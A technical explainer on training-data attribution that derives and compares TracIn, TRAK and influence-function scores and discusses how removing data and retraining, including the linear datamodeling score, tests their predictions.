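# Comparing TracIn, TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions by removing training data and retraining

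## What an attribution score predicts and how removing data tests it

Training-data attribution scores each example in a model's training set by its effect on a chosen output of the trained model. A developer may want to know which photographs led an image classifier to mistake a dog for a fish, or which documents led a language model to produce a particular sentence. Both are counterfactual questions about how the output would differ if the developer had trained the model without those examples. The direct way to find out is to delete the examples, retrain the model and compare the outputs. This is easy for one example and a small model, but doing it for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, takes 50,000 training runs, and retraining a large language model once per document is impractical.

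Attribution methods such as TracIn, TRAK and influence functions with the EK-FAC approximation predict, without retraining, how removing training data would change a model. All three compute their scores from gradients, but they approximate different quantities and need widely different amounts of computing resources. An experimenter can check their predictions by removing the data and retraining the model.

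The *query* is the test input under study, and the *measured output* is the number whose change a method predicts. The measured output may be the loss on the query, a logit (the raw score a classifier gives a class before converting scores into probabilities), or a margin between the correct class and the others.

### Gradients, curvature and the influence function

Training a neural network adjusts numbers called parameters to lower a loss, which measures how badly the network does on the training examples. The gradient of the loss on one example lists how fast that loss changes as each parameter changes. A training step on that example moves the parameters a short distance in the direction opposite to this gradient.

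The simplest way to relate a training example to a query is to take the dot product of their loss gradients, which means multiplying the gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. If the total is positive, a small gradient descent step that lowers the loss on the training example also lowers the loss on the query.

A dot product describes the effect of one small step, whereas deleting an example changes where the parameters settle after full training. In a fully trained model, the gradients from all the examples sum to zero. Without one example, the parameters settle at a different point, and how far they move depends on the curvature of the loss on the remaining examples. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, describes this curvature. Deleting an example barely moves the parameters in directions of high curvature, where the loss rises steeply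 on either side, but it can move them far in flat directions, even if the example's gradient there is small.

The influence function combines the gradients with the Hessian. It comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it into deep learning. The derivation starts by giving one training example z a little extra weight ε in the average loss. Before the change, the gradient of the average loss is zero, since the parameters sit at a minimum. The extra weight adds a push of ε times g(z), the gradient of the loss on z, and the parameters shift until the curvature of the loss supplies an equal push the other way. To first order, that shift is −ε H⁻¹ g(z), where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. In a set of N equally weighted examples, deleting z means setting ε to −1/N, so the parameters move by H⁻¹ g(z) / N.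 The dot product of this movement with the query's loss gradient, g(q), gives the predicted change in the query's loss:

**rise in query loss on removing z ≈ (1/N) · g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)**

The factor 1/N is the same for every example and does not affect the ranking, so the attribution score is g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z). If the Hessian were the identity matrix, the score would be the dot product of the two gradients.

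From here on, a positive score means that the example supports the measured output, so removing it should lower the correct-class margin or raise the query's loss. For a margin or a logit f, where higher is better, the same convention gives −∇f ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z). Setting f to minus the loss cancels the two minus signs and gives the formula above. Published formulas differ in sign. Koh and Liang's has a minus sign in front because it gives the change in loss when an example *gains* weight. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) writes the influence function without one. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) defines influence as the effect of removal and notes that statisticians usually mean the effect of adding weight. Anyone who compares scores from two code libraries has to check the sign first.

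### A two-parameter example

Suppose a model has two parameters and the query's loss gradient is (1, 1). Training example A has gradient (2, 0), and training example B has gradient (0, 1). The Hessian is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.5, so multiplying a gradient by the inverse Hessian divides its first entry by 4 and its second by 0.5.

| Example | Gradient | Gradient dot product | Score with inverse Hessian |
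|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |

The dot product ranks A above B, but the influence function scores B four times as high as A. B's gradient is half as large as A's, but it acts on a parameter that little else in the training data constrains, whereas the rest of the data tightly constrains A's parameter, so removing B changes the model more.

The same thing happens with real data. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and recomputed the scores without the Hessian. Every training image with the same label as the query then scored as helpful, because pixel values are never negative. With the Hessian included, many of those images scored as harmful.

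Real Hessians also have almost flat directions, along which the inverse becomes very large. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small number λ to every diagonal entry of the Hessian before inverting it. In the example above, λ = 1 gives A a score of 0.4 and B a score of 0.67. At λ = 3 the two tie at about 0.29, and beyond that A leads again, as it does under the dot product. Heavy damping therefore brings an influence function close to a scaled gradient dot product, and the choice of λ can determine which example ranks highest.

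Nobody can compute the formula exactly for a large network. With n training examples and p parameters, Koh and Liang estimate that forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. The smallest GPT-2 language model has about 124 million parameters, so its Hessian would have some 15 million billion entries and fill about 60 petabytes at four bytes each. Koh and Liang avoided forming the matrix by solving for H⁻¹ g(q) iteratively. They did this only once per query, then took the dot product of the result with each training gradient. But Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, point out that the solve often takes thousands of iterations, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

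Besides the Hessian's size, there is a problem with the derivation, which assumes that the model is at the unique minimum of its loss. Developers usually stop training a network early, and many different parameter settings may fit the data equally well. The Hessian can then have zero or negative eigenvalues, and the formula loses its original meaning. Grosse and colleagues replace the Hessian with a related matrix, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which never has negative eigenvalues and which damping makes safely invertible. The three methods differ largely in how they handle H⁻¹: TracIn leaves it out, TRAK substitutes a far smaller matrix built from compressed gradients, and EK-FAC approximates it one layer at a time.

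### Three ways to remove data

An experimenter can test attribution scores by deleting one example, a random part of the data, or the examples that a method ranks highest.

Leave-one-out removal is closest to the formula because removing one example in many thousands is a small change in weight. Koh and Liang picked a handwritten digit that their logistic regression had misclassified and found the 500 training examples with the largest scores in absolute value. They removed each example in turn, retrained, and found that the actual change in loss closely matched the predicted change. Logistic regression has a single best solution, so every rerun ends in the same place. But neural networks trained on identical data with different random seeds turn out different, and this training noise can be larger than the effect of one example among 50,000.

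To test the scores with random subsets, the experimenter removes a large share of the data, typically half, and repeats this many times with different subsets. Removing this much data changes the output enough to measure, and the test covers every example, including the unimportant ones. It doesn't show the effect of any single example, but it does show whether the scores, taken together, predict which subsets produce a higher output.

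Top-ranked removal deletes the training examples with the highest scores for a query, retrains the model, and measures how much worse it does on that query. Since losing any data may do some harm, the test needs a comparison with random deletions of the same size. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), for instance, adds up each training passage's scores over 50 validation passages, removes the highest-scoring passages, fine-tunes GPT-2 again from its original weights, and repeats this with randomly chosen passages. Top-ranked removal is the test closest to how people use attribution, because a user reads the first few results and ignores the rest. However, a method could pass it and still rank the remaining 99% of the data badly.

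### The linear datamodeling score

Most comparisons of attribution methods report a number based on random subsets, the linear datamodeling score or LDS. Park and colleagues introduced it together with TRAK. For one query, the computation runs as follows:

1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a new model on each subset and record its measured output on the query.
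3. For each subset, add up the method's scores for the examples in it. This sum is the method's prediction.
4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded outputs, which compares the order of the two lists and disregards the sizes of the gaps.

The method's LDS is the average of these correlations over many queries. It is 1 when the predicted order is right for every query and around 0 when the scores are uninformative.

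Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough for the average to settle. *LoRIF* (2026) uses 100 subsets, each with half the data, and *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 retrainings. Because training noise enters at step 2, *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) uses the expected output over all random seeds in its formal definition. Experimenters approximate this by training several models on each subset and averaging their outputs.

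Suppose the training set has four examples, a, b, c and d, with attribution scores of 3, 1, −2 and 0.5, and the measured output is a margin. The experimenter retrains the model separately on four of the six possible two-example subsets.

| Subset | Summed scores | Rank | Retrained output | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 4 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 |
| {a, c} | 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 2 |
| {b, d} | 1.5 | 2 | 0.9 | 3 |
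| {c, d} | −1.5 | 4 | 0.3 | 4 |

The method ranks the best and worst subsets correctly but swaps the two in the middle. The rank differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 2. Spearman's formula therefore gives 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.8. The Pearson correlation of the original values is higher, about 0.96, because the two swapped subsets had nearly equal predictions.

Multiplying every score by ten does not change the LDS, because the order of the sums stays the same. Adding the same constant to every score does not change it either, because all subsets have the same size and every sum shifts by the same amount. A method can therefore reach a perfect LDS and still be badly wrong about how *much* an output would change. Reversing the sign of every score does change the LDS, for example from 0.8 to −0.8.

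The score sums over the examples kept for training, but it still tests removal. The attribution scores of the whole training set have a fixed total, so the sum over the kept half is that total minus the sum over the discarded half. Ranking subsets by the sum over their kept examples therefore gives the reverse of ranking them by the sum over their discarded examples.

### When effects do not add up

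Step 3 assumes additivity, meaning that the effect of a group is the sum of the effects of its members. Quirke and colleagues state this as the premise of every method in their open-source attribution library. Influence functions are additive because their formula multiplies every gradient by the same matrix H⁻¹, so the predicted shift for a group is the sum of the individual shifts. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) stress in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that the additivity comes from the first-order approximation and that the effects of actual retraining are not additive.

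Near-duplicates are the standard counterexample to additivity. Suppose two training images are almost the same. Removing one barely changes the output because the other remains, but removing both may lower it sharply. The sum of the two leave-one-out effects then understates the joint effect. If the training set instead starts with neither image, adding the second after the first changes the output little, so the sum of their separate effects overstates what the pair contributes.

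How much this matters depends on which examples are removed. Koh, Ang and colleagues tried to make summed influence fail by removing groups of examples that mostly resembled one another or all strongly influenced the same test point. For each of five datasets, they assembled 1,700 groups, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training data, and retrained a logistic regression without each group. The predicted and actual effects had rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, even though the predictions were often far too small. The same paper constructs cases in which the ranking is also wrong, so the high correlations depend partly on the datasets.

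It is also partly due to the simple model. Heo and colleagues deleted groups of deliberately similar examples across six pairings of dataset and model, some of which used neural networks. Summed influence correlated strongly with the retraining results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but hardly at all on the harder pairings. Correcting for interactions between pairs of examples raised the correlation by as much as 0.67. A sum can also mislead because a predicted group effect near zero may mean either that no member matters much or that large effects in opposite directions cancel (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026, *Groups Don't Move as One*).

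*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) gives a case in which summing scores loses all the information about which pairs of training groups produce a working model. There are four groups of training data, and the model answers correctly only if its training set includes group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. By symmetry, each group should get a quarter of the credit. Every pair then has a summed score of one half, yet four of the six pairs produce a working model and two do not. The LDS is undefined because identical predictions cannot be ranked. The paper also reports a milder form of this problem in retraining experiments. On a reasoning task with eight groups, built so that the groups would interact strongly, a flexible model of subset effects predicted the retrained outputs with a rank correlation of 0.74. The correlation fell to 0.39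 when that model was reduced to one score per group and the scores were summed.

Random halves of a large dataset test additivity less severely than any of these cases. If CIFAR-10 contains a cluster of 20 near-duplicates, a random half of the data nearly always keeps about ten of them. The chance that it loses all 20 is roughly one in a million, so an LDS experiment almost never includes the case where the sum of the scores is most wrong. Removing the top-ranked examples tends to delete the whole cluster, because near-duplicates have similar gradients and rank close together. If effects did add up, the most damaging group of a given size would be the examples at the top of the ranking. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes choosing the group this way as a shortcut that takes little compute but ignores interactions between examples. A good LDS is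 therefore weak evidence about the effect of deleting a method's top hundred examples.

### Datamodels, the expensive reference

Additive scores can also be computed without gradients, by fitting them to the results of retraining. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained many networks on random subsets of the data and recorded each network's correct-class margin on a query, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts the margin from one input per training example, set to 1 if the example was in the subset and 0 if not. The fitted weight of each example is its attribution score. Since most examples should have almost no effect on a given query, the regression includes a penalty that drives small weights to zero.

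With 50,000 weights to estimate, a regression without that penalty, fitted to 300,000 trained networks, made worse predictions for new subsets than one with a well-chosen penalty fitted to 10,000.

For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of the data. Each took about 17 seconds on one A100 graphics processor, so a machine with eight of these could train 40,000 a day and the whole collection in roughly a week. The same networks work for every query, because each one's margin can be measured on all the test images. On new random halves, the correlation between the summed weights and the average output of retrained networks was above 0.99, so the additivity assumption introduces very little error for random subsets of this dataset.

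The datamodel's predictions also held up under targeted removal. The same authors deleted between 10 and 1,280 images per query, chosen by several rules, including the highest datamodel weights. Across all the deletions, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.98. For about a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 training images chosen by these weights was enough to make retrained networks misclassify the test image on average. It is less certain how well linear datamodels work on other data. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, provide a way to estimate the error of the best linear datamodel without fitting one, so an experimenter can check the linearity premise on a new dataset.

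Park and colleagues call the datamodel an "oracle" of sorts. Its weights directly solve a least-squares version of the prediction task that the LDS evaluates, so with enough trained networks they show roughly how well any additive method could do. With too few, they perform well below that level, and Park and colleagues warn that accurate estimates may take tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs. A datamodel also measures something slightly different from a gradient method. It describes how networks respond to the data on average across random seeds, whereas a gradient computed on one trained network also depends on that network's particular initialisation and data order.

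## TracIn: adding up gradient dot products along the training run

An influence function starts from the finished model and estimates where the parameters would settle without a given example. TracIn instead follows the training run and adds up how much the query's loss fell each time training used the example. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, designed it to be simple. It needs saved copies of the model and a way to compute gradients, but no Hessian, and it does not assume that training has reached a minimum.

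### From one training step to a score

Suppose stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one example at a time. At step t it uses example z with learning rate η_t, so the parameters θ_t move by −η_t g_t(z), where g_t(z) is the gradient of the loss on z at that moment. To first order, the query's loss changes by the dot product of its own gradient with this movement. Writing the change as a fall in loss removes the minus sign:

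**fall in query loss at step t ≈ η_t · g_t(q)ᵀ g_t(z)**

The error in this approximation is of the order of η_t², which is small when the steps are small.

The ideal TracIn score of z is the actual fall in the query's loss, summed over the training steps that used z. Each step uses exactly one example, so the scores of all training examples add up to the query's loss before training minus its loss afterwards. If the loss went from 2.3 to 0.1, the scores sum to 2.2. The sign convention is the same as before. Pruthi and colleagues call examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents.

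Real training averages the gradients of a batch of b examples at each step, and there is no obvious way to divide the resulting change in loss among them. The first-order approximation provides one because it is a sum with one term per example. Each example z in the batch receives (η_t / b) · g_t(q)ᵀ g_t(z), and adding these terms over all the steps that used z gives TracIn proper. On a small MNIST network, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the approximate and actual changes in loss at each step for 100 test images, so the formula describes single steps well, at least on that network.

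### Replacing the steps with checkpoints

Tracing every step would mean replaying the whole training run for each new query. Developers do, however, routinely save the parameters at intervals, and the practical version, TracInCP, uses these checkpoints as a sketch of the run:

**TracInCP(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ · gᵢ(q)ᵀ gᵢ(z)**

The sum is over the chosen checkpoints. Both gradients are computed with the parameters saved at checkpoint i, and ηᵢ is the learning rate used between the previous checkpoint and checkpoint i. The derivation assumes that training visits each example once between consecutive checkpoints, but in practice the checkpoints are much further apart. For CIFAR-10, Pruthi and colleagues trained for 270 passes over the data and used nine checkpoints, taking every 30th. Weighting the nine equally gave similar results to weighting them by learning rate.

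TracInCP scores all examples at the same parameters, whether or not a recent batch contained them. Two identical images therefore get the same score, whereas in the original version they get different scores if they fall in different batches. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), those scores can differ by several orders of magnitude. TracInCP can also score an example that was never in the training set, since the sum then estimates what a step on it would have done at each checkpoint.

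Pruthi and colleagues recommend choosing checkpoints from stretches where the loss is falling steadily, because the loss fluctuates very early in training and the gradients after convergence are too small to add much. On MNIST, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than those from the last checkpoint did. Different checkpoints also bring out different examples. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with deliberately wrong labels, the 30th checkpoint ranked more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, while the 150th ranked more mislabelled trucks there, probably because the network learns the classes at different times.

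### What the sum leaves out

For predicting the effect of removing data, TracIn's most important omission is how one training step affects later ones. Suppose the loss has curvature h in a single parameter, and the learning rate is η. If an example pushes the parameter in one direction, the next step's gradient changes and moves it partly back, leaving a fraction 1 − ηh of the push. After 50 further steps, about half a percent of the push remains if ηh = 0.1, and 95% remains if ηh = 0.001. TracIn counts the push in full in both cases. Leaving out the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, amounts to ignoring this effect of curvature in later steps. Methods such as SOURCE and MAGIC follow each push through the remaining steps.

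TracIn also treats near-duplicates differently from leave-one-out removal. If two identical photographs helped the network learn to recognise a query, TracInCP gives both a high score, because a step on either one lowered the loss. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the photographs are influential together and removing only one of them hides that. This is reasonable if the purpose is to explain how the loss fell. But TracIn isn't designed to measure the effect of deleting one example, so even a perfect TracIn score could fail a leave-one-out test.

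The derivation also assumes plain SGD, but developers train most modern models with AdamW, which carries momentum from step to step and rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients. An example's raw gradient therefore no longer gives the direction in which the example moves the model. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested the effect of this mismatch on a related formula that does include later steps. They trained models with AdamW, left one example out of one update, continued training, and compared the actual change in loss with the prediction. For GPT-2 at the lowest learning rate they tried, the rank correlation between the two was 0.48 with the formula derived for SGD and 0.84 with one derived for AdamW. TracIn also assumes SGD, and it leaves out later steps as well. LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data,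 partly corrects for the optimiser. *dattri-LLM* (2026) describes it as TracIn with gradients adjusted for Adam and a cosine in place of the dot product.

Finally, TracInCP computes gradients only at saved checkpoints. If an example's gradient matched the query's only briefly between two checkpoints, that match does not add to the example's score.

### What it costs

TracInCP needs the gradient of every training example at every checkpoint, so its running time grows with the product of the numbers of examples, parameters and checkpoints. Nine checkpoints and 50,000 images require 450,000 gradients. Training for 270 passes processes 13.5 million images, so by this count scoring takes about a thirtieth as much computation as training, though computing gradients one example at a time is less efficient than computing them for a batch. The fraction is much larger for a model trained for only one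 or two passes. *Traceprop* (2026) notes that the extra pass over the data often takes more computation than the fine-tuning run it is meant to explain, and avoids that pass by storing gradients already computed during training.

Storage is the other constraint. To answer new queries quickly, a user has to store the training gradients, each of which has as many entries as the model has parameters. Pruthi and colleagues shorten the gradients in two ways, which they often combine.

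TracIn can be computed using only some layers, usually the last. When a layer multiplies an input vector x by a matrix of weights, the gradient for those weights is the outer product of x with an error vector δ, which describes how the loss depends on the layer's output. The dot product of two such gradients is therefore (δ · δ′)(x · x′), which can be computed without writing out either gradient in full. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes about 3,000 multiplications instead of 2 million. But the 2022 survey describes attacks on training data that are visible only in a network's first layer, and cites later work from the TracIn group which found that relying on the last layer gives worse results.

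The second is random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a random matrix with d rows, where d is far smaller than the number of parameters. If the entries of the matrix are independent with mean zero and variance 1/d, the dot product of two compressed gradients equals the original dot product on average, and a larger d reduces the noise. For ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images, Pruthi and colleagues compressed the last layer's gradients to 1,472 numbers each. At four bytes per number, the compressed gradients take up about 7.5 gigabytes per checkpoint, compared with roughly 10 terabytes uncompressed. A user can then join the compressed gradients from all checkpoints into one vector per image and find the top proponents with ordinary nearest-neighbour software.

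### The final checkpoint and the trouble with large gradients

The version that takes the least compute uses only the finished model. The sum then has a single term, and the learning rate no longer affects the ranking, which leaves the plain gradient dot product. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) list this as "Grad-Dot" in *dattri*, a software library for attribution. Pruthi and colleagues warn that scores from the final model alone can be noisy.

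The dot product of two gradients is the cosine of the angle between them times the length of each. For a given query at a single checkpoint, the query's gradient has the same length for every training example, so an example can rank high because its gradient points in a similar direction to the query's or because its gradient is very long. Gradients are long mostly where the model does badly. In the last layer of a classifier, δ is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. With two classes, if the model gives one training image's correct label a probability of 0.99 and another's a probability of 0.01, the second image's δ is 99 times as long. If the layer's inputs are equally long for both images, the second outranks the first even when its cosine with the query is 0.01 and the first's is 0.9. The second image will also outrank the first for many other queries.

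Pruthi and colleagues found that training examples the model had misclassified turned up as strong proponents or opponents of many queries, so they filtered these out before showing the top results for a text classifier and for ImageNet.

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, measured how often this happens. Using classifiers for images, text and tables, they found the top-ranked training example for each of 500 test inputs and checked whether its class matched the one the model predicted. They also randomly merged the original classes into two large ones, trained on those, and checked whether the top-ranked example came from the same original class as the test input.

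| Score | Same class | Same original class after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |

On CIFAR-10, examples with very long gradients were rare, but the dot product and the influence function selected almost only these examples. So correcting for curvature did not fix the problem here, and the influence function did worse than the dot product.

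### The cosine variant

Gradient cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, so only direction counts. In the earlier two-parameter example, where the dot product scored A twice as high as B, the cosine gives both 0.71. Normalising at each checkpoint also prevents early checkpoints, where losses are high and all gradients are long, from outweighing the rest of the sum. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) applies this change to TracInCP under the name GAS. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) also scales gradients to unit length, after correcting them for curvature, because outliers otherwise appeared as proponents of many queries.

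It is less clear that the cosine better predicts the effect of removing examples. An example with a larger gradient moves the parameters further during training, and the cosine discards that information. The dot product with a group's total gradient is also the sum of the members' dot products, but cosines don't generally add up this way, and the linear datamodeling score sums them anyway. Hanawa and colleagues tested whether the top result would look sensible to a user, but a photograph of the right class can look sensible even when it is one of thousands that could each be removed with little effect on the model.

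### How the original paper tested TracIn

Pruthi and colleagues mainly tested whether TracIn finds wrong labels. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, changed the labels of 10% of the training images to the wrong class the network scored highest, and trained again. Then they ranked the images by self-influence, which is each image's score with itself as the query. A mislabelled image should rank high, because little else in the data supports its label. The first 20% of TracInCP's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with below 50% for influence functions and for representer points, another attribution method. All three methods used only the last layer, but TracIn also did better than both on MNIST, where TracIn and the influence function used every layer.

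The dot product of a gradient with itself is its squared length, so self-influence under TracInCP is a weighted sum of squared gradient lengths. The experiment therefore shows only that mislabelled images have long gradients. Long gradients also spoil rankings for ordinary queries. Gradient cosine cannot do this task because the cosine of a gradient with itself is always 1, and it scores no better than random on the task in the *dattri* benchmark.

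The other evidence came from inspecting individual examples. Most proponents of an ImageNet picture shared its label, while the opponents of a chameleon picture included an agama, which is a similar lizard, but also broccoli and jackfruit. In *TracIn*, a post on Google's research blog, Liu and Pruthi (2021) add an example from a model that interprets voice assistant commands. The top opponent of "disable my alarm" was "disable my timer", spoken while an alarm was active, which suggested to them that people mix up the two words.

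Pruthi and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 models after correcting the mislabeled examples that each method had found, and TracIn's corrections raised test accuracy the most. But they never tested whether TracIn's scores predict how much removing training examples changes a query's loss.

### TracIn in current work

TracIn-style scores remain in wide use, partly because they suit settings where retraining from scratch makes little sense. In online reinforcement learning, a model acts, collects records, updates itself on them, and repeats. Each record changes the model and so changes the data it collects next. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu et al., 2025) handles this by scoring records only within a single round. To save compute when filtering data, it takes gradients only at the round's starting parameters, so each score is again a single dot product.

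In one experiment, Hu and colleagues deleted the records with negative scores, repeated the round from the same starting point, and consistently got a better-performing model. Across six simulated environments, filtering in every round matched standard training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds, while deleting records at random did worse than standard training. When they trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to produce less toxic text, filtering cut total running time to about a quarter. These removal experiments show that the sign of the score is informative over a short stretch of training. They do not test whether the scores rank individual records correctly, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores have no clear counterfactual interpretation.

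*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses the same kind of dot product to score episodes when training language models to reason. *Influcoder* (2026) instead uses the cosine similarity between gradients of LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights for fine-tuning, and trains a separate model to reproduce the rankings. *CompassPlay* (2026) compared the two measures in a system where one model sets problems for another and earns a reward when a problem's gradient matches a reference gradient. The dot product led early on unfamiliar problems, but over the last quarter of training the cosine run had higher average accuracy on both familiar problems (58.3% vs. 56.0% for the dot product) and unfamiliar ones (48.1% vs. 45.2%). There was one run of each, so gaps of two or three points could be training noise.

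## TRAK: treating the network as a linear model with compressed gradients

TRAK corrects for curvature, which TracIn does not, and it does so with a much smaller matrix than the full Hessian. Park and colleagues started from logistic regression, which already had an accurate formula for the effect of deleting one example, and looked for a way to treat a trained neural network as a logistic regression. TRAK stands for Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel. The kernel is a table of dot products between examples' gradients, and "after" means that the gradients come from the end of training.

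### One Newton step in logistic regression

A logistic regression multiplies each entry of an input x by a parameter and adds up the results. The total is the log-odds, log(c / (1 − c)), where c is the probability the model gives to the correct class. (For examples of the negative class, the formula holds if the sign of x is flipped.) The gradient of the loss on a training example z is −(1 − c(z)) times its input.

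Deleting z leaves the remaining gradients unbalanced. Newton's method estimates where the parameters settle by treating the loss as a quadratic bowl and dividing the leftover gradient by the curvature of the remaining loss. Repeated steps would reach the exact minimum, but the formula that Park and colleagues took from a 1981 paper by Daryl Pregibon stops after the first. It predicts that removing z lowers the query's log-odds by

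**(1 − c(z)) · x(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ x(z) / (1 − h(z))**

Here H is the Hessian of the total training loss. For logistic regression it equals XᵀRX, where the rows of X are the training inputs and R is diagonal with entry c(1 − c) for each example. The numerator is the ordinary influence function. The denominator contains the leverage h(z) = c(z)(1 − c(z)) · x(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ x(z), which is roughly the share of the curvature in z's direction that comes from z. Removing z also removes that curvature, so the parameters move a little further than the influence function predicts.

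A model whose only parameter is the log-odds of a "yes", fitted to 75 yes answers and 25 no answers, gives a yes a probability of 0.75. Each answer adds 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 to the curvature, so H is 18.75. The influence function predicts that deleting one yes will lower the log-odds by 0.25 / 18.75 = 0.0133. Correcting for the answer's leverage of 0.01 raises this prediction to 0.0135, and the actual fall after refitting is 0.0134. For deleting one no, the corrected prediction is a rise of 0.0404, and the actual rise is 0.0408. This effect is about three times as large because the model gives a no a probability of only 0.25, which leaves an error, 1 − c, of 0.75 instead of 0.25.

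### From a network to a logistic regression

A network's log-odds f are not a linear function of its parameters θ. TRAK replaces them with a straight-line approximation around the trained parameters θ̂:

**f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ̂) + ∇f(z; θ̂)ᵀ (θ − θ̂)**

In this approximation, the gradient ∇f(z; θ̂) takes the place of the input x, and the other terms add up to a constant for each example, which does not change the derivation of the Newton step. The result is a logistic regression with one input per network parameter. These inputs, or features, should come from the whole network. When Park and colleagues used only last-layer gradients, the linear datamodeling score (LDS) fell from 0.516 to 0.198 on CIFAR-2, the cat and dog images from CIFAR-10.

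Classifiers usually have more than two classes, and splitting a problem with 1,000 classes into pairs would create about a million binary problems. TRAK avoids this by using the log-odds of the correct class against all the others together. The usual training loss, −log c, then equals log(1 + e^−f), which is the loss of a binary logistic regression, for any number of classes.

A linear approximation also fits the log-odds better than it fits the loss. Suppose the model is confident on a query, with f = 5. The loss is about 0.007 and almost flat, so a straight line tangent at that point predicts that a fall of 10 in the log-odds would raise the loss by about 0.07, when the true rise is 5. Park and colleagues therefore linearise the log-odds and use the logistic regression to account for the curved relation between log-odds and loss. They also cite earlier evidence that sums of per-example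 scores predict log-odds well.

The network's training minimises the loss, however, so the gradient that moves its parameters is that of the loss. By the chain rule, the two gradients differ by a single factor:

**∇L(z) = −(1 − c(z)) · ∇f(z)**

Substituting this into the influence function for a margin, −∇f(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z), gives (1 − c(z)) · ∇f(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f(z). The weight 1 − c(z) converts the log-odds gradient of a training example into its loss gradient. The query's gradient has no such weight because the output measured for the query is the log-odds.

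The same construction works for any loss that is convex in the chosen output. The weight is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. For a language model that fills in masked words, Park and colleagues treat each prediction as a separate classification problem and add up the log-odds of the correct tokens.

### Compressing the gradients

A logistic regression with hundreds of millions of inputs is still too large to invert. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix P with k columns, where k is usually a few thousand, and uses the compressed gradient φ(z) = Pᵀ∇f(z) as the features. The score from one trained model is

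**φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) · (1 − c(z))**

where Φ is a table with one row of k compressed features for each training example. The matrix ΦᵀΦ has only k rows and k columns. With k = 4,000 it has 16 million entries, however large the network is.

The formula leaves out two parts of the Newton step, the leverage in the denominator and the diagonal matrix R. Park and colleagues tested these omissions on CIFAR-2 with k = 2,000, where the finished method reached an LDS of 0.499. Restoring the leverage made no difference. Leverages add up to k, so with 10,000 training images they average 0.2. If most of them are near that average, the denominator scales nearly every score by the same factor, which doesn't change the ranking.

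Putting R back lowered the LDS to 0.403, even though the theory includes it. A likely reason is that R weights images very unequally once a network fits its data well. An image with c = 0.99 gets a weight of about 0.01 and one with c = 0.5 gets 0.25, so a few uncertain images would determine most of the curvature matrix, whereas all images count equally without R.

The inverse matrix is essential. Removing it lowered the LDS to 0.056. Without it, TRAK is a weighted dot product of compressed gradients, which is close to TracIn at a single checkpoint. Removing the weight 1 − c(z) lowered the LDS less, to 0.391.

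TRAK is therefore closely related to the influence function. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) compares TRAK without compression to an influence function that replaces the Hessian with the empirical Fisher matrix, which is the average over training examples of the loss gradient's outer product with itself. They differ mainly in how they weight each example in the curvature matrix. The weight is (1 − c)² for the Fisher matrix, c(1 − c) for the full Newton step and 1 for TRAK as Park and colleagues implemented it.

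### Averaging over models trained on random halves

Scores from one network partly reflect its random seed. TRAK therefore trains M networks, computes the compressed gradients for each with a fresh random matrix, and averages the results. Each network trains on a different random half of the data, so the average resembles the mean leave-one-out effect over many possible training sets. This helps with near-duplicates because some halves contain only one of a pair, which makes that example's effect visible. Scores from random halves also predicted the outputs of models trained on 75% of the data, though somewhat less well.

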